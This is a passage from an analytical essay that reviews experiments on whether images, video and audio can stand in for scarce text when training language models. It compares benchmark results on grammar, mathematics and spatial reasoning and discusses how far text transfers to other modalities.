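A developer who runs out of text can add images or repeat the text. Khandelwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four passes over text were nearly as good as fresh data, which would make a repeated text token worth more than even the highest image rate of 0.50. They also cite a finding that mixture-of-experts models overfit repeated text sooner than other models. Epoch AI's estimate already assumes five passes, so its forecast should be judged by comparing a sixth pass over the text with a first pass over the images.

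A limited literature search found no experiment that makes this comparison directly. The closest is a small one in *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input*. Amariucai and Warstadt (2024) trained models on 10 million or 100 million words from Wikipedia, with between zero and 4 million images, and repeated the text many times. They kept the version of each model that best predicted held-out text, so the text-only models already had the chance to benefit from repetition.

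Adding images to this repeated text made no consistent difference. On a grammar test called BLiMP, the model trained on 10 million words and no images scored 64.0 per cent. Adding 4 million images raised the score to 64.5, while using ten times as much text raised it to 71.3. With 100 million words, the models trained with images scored between 0.9 points lower and 0.6 points higher than the model trained without them. Amariucai and Warstadt trained each model only once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

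*Loop Before You Leap* (Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) replaced half of the text with captioned pictures instead of adding them to it. One model trained on 100 million words of text, and another on 50 million words of text and 50 million words of captions with their pictures, both for ten epochs. The second scored about 3.8 points lower on BLiMP. In a variant that applies the same layers several times, a model trained on the captions without the pictures scored 5.7 points below the text-only model, and adding the pictures recovered 1.85 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that recovery runs from −1.67 to 5.37, so the pictures may have contributed nothing.

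## Effects on language, mathematics and spatial reasoning

Text loss is an average over every token in a test set, so it could stay the same while a model got better at following directions and worse at arithmetic. Non-text data could therefore change a model's abilities even if its exchange rate is zero. Audio, for instance, has a negligible effect on text loss but may still improve or worsen particular abilities. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with scored answers, can detect such changes, but their scores are noisier than loss.

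### Video and captions

Tong and colleagues trained a baseline model on 520 billion text tokens and three multimodal models on the same text plus other data. The first added video without text, the second added captioned images from the web, and the third added both, along with some video labelled with actions. All the models learned to predict text token by token, and the multimodal models also learned to generate images by removing noise from corrupted images.

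Video slightly improved perplexity on held-out web text but worsened it on Notes, the less familiar in-house collection. On both tests, the model with the full mixture did worse than the baseline and the video model, and the model with captioned pictures did worst. The sign of w for video therefore depends on the text used to measure it.

The effect was small on both tests, even though the extra data doubled the number of training tokens. If those tokens had been text, the data term of the loss would have shrunk by about 14 per cent, based on the exponent that Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted for text (β = 0.22).

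Tong and colleagues attribute most of the harm to the language of captions rather than to the pictures. Captions are short and descriptive, so a model that trains on many of them learns a style that is rare on web pages. To test this, the researchers represented 100,000 samples from each dataset as vectors and measured the distance between the average caption and the average web text. It was 0.196 for the original web captions, 0.215 for captions from a stock-photo library and 0.286 for captions that another model had written for the web pictures. The more distant captions raised text perplexity more, especially on Notes.

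Three caption sources are too few for a convincing correlation. The comparison between original and rewritten captions is better evidence, because the pictures came from the same collection and mainly the wording changed. But captions can't be the whole explanation, since the model trained with uncaptioned video also did worse than the baseline on Notes.

### Separate sub-networks

The design of the model may also explain why video had so little effect. In Tong and colleagues' default design, text and image tokens share the attention layers, through which tokens influence one another, but have separate feed-forward networks, which process each token individually. Replacing one shared feed-forward network with two separate ones lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13, with no extra computation per token. Some of this gain may come from the larger total number of parameters, but the result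 suggests that images harm text performance more when both use the same weights.

Using separate networks for text and images may prevent video training from improving text predictions as well as from harming them. Image tokens never update the text network's weights, so what the model learns from video can affect its text predictions only through the shared attention layers. A near-zero effect in this design is therefore weak evidence about what video could contribute to a model that shares more of its weights.

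Tong and colleagues also trained mixture-of-experts models, in which training determines which sub-networks, or experts, handle each modality. Most experts came to handle mainly text, and experts that handled both modalities were more common in later layers. At 10²¹ FLOP, the multimodal version did slightly worse on web text than a text-only version, with a perplexity of 12.3 against 12.0. In the ordinary design, the multimodal model did slightly better, with 13.3 against 13.6. Each gap is only about 0.02 in loss.

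### Benchmark scores with equal text

Tong and colleagues measured language ability only by perplexity. Wu and colleagues also tested their models, which all had the same text budget, on 16 text benchmarks covering general knowledge, coding, mathematics, logic and common sense.

The table compares the text-only models with those trained on the most multimodal data, 75 billion tokens. The maze and map questions come from SpatialEval, one of the 16 benchmarks. They describe a layout in words, without a picture.

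| Active parameters | Average of 16 benchmarks, text only | The same, with multimodal data | Maze and map questions, text only | The same, with multimodal data | Gain on maze and map questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 22.75 | 22.32 | 28.24 | 27.94 | −0.30 |
| 128 million | 24.97 | 24.70 | 27.89 | 30.17 | +2.28 |
| 340 million | 30.43 | 30.18 | 26.40 | 32.39 | +5.99 |
| 590 million | 33.63 | 34.31 | 29.87 | 38.93 | +9.06 |
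| 874 million | 37.30 | 36.71 | 32.65 | 33.07 | +0.42 |
| 3 billion | 44.77 | 46.03 | 35.95 | 41.43 | +5.48 |

The overall averages are close at all six model sizes, and the multimodal model is behind at four of them. The effect is larger on the maze and map questions, where the multimodal model does better. This gain peaks at 590 million parameters and nearly disappears at 874 million, although Wu and colleagues write that it increases with model size.

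The gain at 3 billion parameters is also uncertain. The text-only model scored 40.28 on these questions after 225 billion tokens, then fell to 35.95 over the last 25 billion. The final multimodal model scored only 1.2 points above the earlier 40.28.

Results in mathematics depend on the test. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.75 with text alone, 50.49 with 25 billion multimodal tokens, 53.90 with 50 billion and 52.39 with 75 billion. On the harder problems of the MATH benchmark, all three multimodal models scored slightly below the text-only one. The multimodal data also contained text, so the GSM8K gain is not clear evidence that pictures help with arithmetic.

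### Removing the image content

In *More Than Seeing*, Wu and colleagues trained two versions of each model, one with images and one with every image patch replaced by the same meaningless padding token. They kept the image-and-text examples in both versions because leaving them out would have removed their captions and documents too. Both versions trained on identical text in the same order, with the same sequence lengths and number of training steps, so any consistent difference between them must come from the content of the images.

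The model with images has the same language scores as the 3-billion-parameter model in the earlier study, so that study's text-only model can be used as a third comparison. The text-only average below is calculated from that model's individual scores.

| Benchmark | Text only | Multimodal data, images blanked | Multimodal data with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 text benchmarks | 45.36 | 45.75 | 46.33 |
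| GSM8K (word problems) | 48.75 | 53.83 | 52.39 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 26.70 | 26.25 | 26.30 |
| BBH (logic) | 44.97 | 45.04 | 40.84 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 48.68 | 52.12 | 54.23 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 60.24 | 58.65 | 62.95 |

The model with blanked images has the highest score on GSM8K, so the pictures did not cause the improvement on math word problems. The accompanying text or the extra training steps could have caused it, or it could be chance. The same applies to more than half of the coding improvement on MBPP+.

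The version with images did better than the blanked version in three categories: coding by 2.6 points, general understanding by 1.1 and common sense by 0.8. It did 0.7 points worse in mathematics and 4.2 points worse in logic. These differences are not very reliable, because Wu and colleagues trained each version once, and the logic score of the model with images had been 2.8 points higher at the previous checkpoint. On HumanEval+, one of the two coding tests, the advantage is five problems out of 164. All of the gain in common sense comes from SIQA, since the other three tests in that category show a small net loss.

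The models did learn from the images, since blanking them raised the loss on the accompanying text by about 3 per cent at the smallest compute budget and 8 per cent at the largest. The loss on ordinary text hardly changed, so a model can evidently get steadily better at using images to predict captions without getting better at predicting ordinary text.

### Spatial reasoning

Wu and colleagues also gave the matched models 15 text-only tests of spatial reasoning. At 3 billion parameters, the model with images averaged 44.25 per cent and the blanked version 39.87 per cent, a gap of 4.4 points. The gap was 3.6 points at 128 million parameters, about 1.2 points at 590 and 874 million, and close to zero at 71 and 340 million.

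The final checkpoint happens to be a favourable one. Over the 13 checkpoints at which the researchers tested the largest models, the average gap was 1.9 points, and on three occasions the blanked version was marginally ahead. Still, the advantage recurs more often than one would expect from chance alone, and it is concentrated in particular kinds of task:

- Planning the moves needed to stack blocks into a tower improved by 5.2 points on average during training.
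- Navigation, such as following a route or finding a path through a maze, improved by 3.0 points.
- Locating objects in a described scene improved by 2.9 points.
- Spatial relations, geometry and everyday physical knowledge changed by less than 0.6 points on average.

Wu and colleagues suggest that pictures help a model keep track of a changing arrangement. The block-stacking answers partly fit this explanation. The model with images produced 523 legal plans that didn't reach the goal, compared with 1,121 for the blanked version, whose plans were more often too short. But the model with images attempted an illegal move in 882 answers, compared with 427, often by trying to pick up a block with another on top. Overall, it solved 27.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 21.0 per cent for the blanked version.

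The weak result for everyday physical knowledge matters for the forecasts because the case for training on video relies heavily on models learning how objects behave. However, the test is narrow. The model chooses between two solutions to a practical problem, and text may already teach most of what this requires. The training data also contained still images rather than video, so it did not show how objects move.

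Another possible weakness of the experiment is that captions are harder to predict without their pictures, and training on such captions might slightly damage a model. Some of the gap between the two versions could then come from harm done by the blanks rather than help from the pictures. A further version trained without the multimodal examples would help to separate the two effects, but Wu and colleagues tested their text-only models only on the maze and map questions, and with different prompts.

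### Adding video to a finished language model

A developer who has run out of text might also continue training an existing language model on video. Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* with Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Mid-training is a stage between general pretraining and the final tuning for particular tasks. The researchers trained the model only to predict the next visual token in 7 million YouTube clips, or 64.4 billion visual tokens, without captions or any other text.

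The researchers then tuned the model on 3.9 million images with questions and answers. They gave the same tuning to the original model, which had not gone through the video stage. The tuning made both models worse at mathematics and multi-step reasoning.

| Benchmark | Original model | Image tuning only | Video, then image tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.41 | 49.92 | 54.77 |
| MATH500 | 45.63 | 27.98 | 29.17 |
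| BBH | 38.89 | 23.92 | 29.40 |
| Average of 14 text benchmarks | 51.38 | 48.03 | 48.89 |

The model trained with video scored 18.6 points lower on GSM8K than the language model the researchers started from, while the one trained without video scored 23.5 points lower. Video training was therefore associated with a smaller loss in mathematical ability, though still a large one. The researchers suggest that the video stage had already accustomed the model to visual tokens, so the later tuning had to change it less. If so, video training helps by limiting the damage from that particular kind of tuning, which a developer who wanted only a better text model could skip altogether.

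Even the protection is uncertain, because Hwang and colleagues found that two tuning runs from the same starting point could differ by 11.7 points on BBH, twice the apparent benefit of video on that test. They also tested the model only after the image tuning, so their results don't separate the effect of the video from its interaction with the tuning.

The study offers some support for the idea that caption language causes harm. When Hwang and colleagues trained the model to write a caption for the current or next frame instead of predicting visual tokens, its average text score after tuning was about 47.4, which is 0.6 points below the model with no video stage and 1.5 below the one that predicted visual tokens. These gaps are also small relative to the variation between runs, but they are in the same direction as the results of Tong and colleagues.

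### Transfer from text to other modalities

Text helps with vision more consistently than vision helps with text. Tong and colleagues trained models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion text tokens with the same five amounts of captioned-image tokens. Adding text to a fixed number of image tokens consistently improved image generation. Adding images to a fixed amount of text slightly improved perplexity on web text and slightly worsened it on Notes. Text helps more consistently partly because image generators receive their instructions in words, so a better understanding of language directly improves the images.

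Text also helped models answer questions about pictures. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of ordinary text did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

Training a model to reason in text can also improve its reasoning about images, audio and video. Mistral AI reported in *Magistral* (2025) that reinforcement learning on text alone improved its model's reasoning about images. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, tested a similar approach on questions that require combining a video's images and sound. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes in text, images, audio and video, on worked examples in text and then used reinforcement learning on text questions. Its average over nine audio-visual reasoning scores rose from 39.80 to 49.39. Training on audio and video raised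 the average to 47.37 and took more than twice as much computing time. The two methods used different worked examples, so the comparison is only a rough measure of the value of text relative to audio and video.

Many of the text questions came from written descriptions of videos, which might have given the model indirect access to visual content. But when a text-only language model generated all the scenarios and questions, the average still rose by 7.7 points.

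A diagnostic test helps explain why text was enough. Cheng and colleagues asked nine models about single facts in videos, and the models averaged 94.7 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 64.1 per cent on questions that required combining two facts that all nine had identified correctly. The models could see and hear well enough but often failed to reason from one fact to the next, a skill they could practise in text. Text did not replace perceptual training, however, because the text-only method made the models worse at perception, and the researchers needed a smaller amount of audio-visual training to restore it.

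Cheng and colleagues worked with models that had already learned all the modalities, and the text stages used only about half a billion tokens, so their results are weak evidence about pretraining. But they show why successful transfer between modalities is not in itself evidence for a high w. Text can replace some visual data because words can express the reasoning that visual tasks require. For video to replace text, models would have to learn from footage the mathematics, logic and factual knowledge that people mostly write down, and in these experiments pictures helped mainly with layouts and movement. A shortage of text would also hold back multimodal models, since they depend on it for much of their reasoning.
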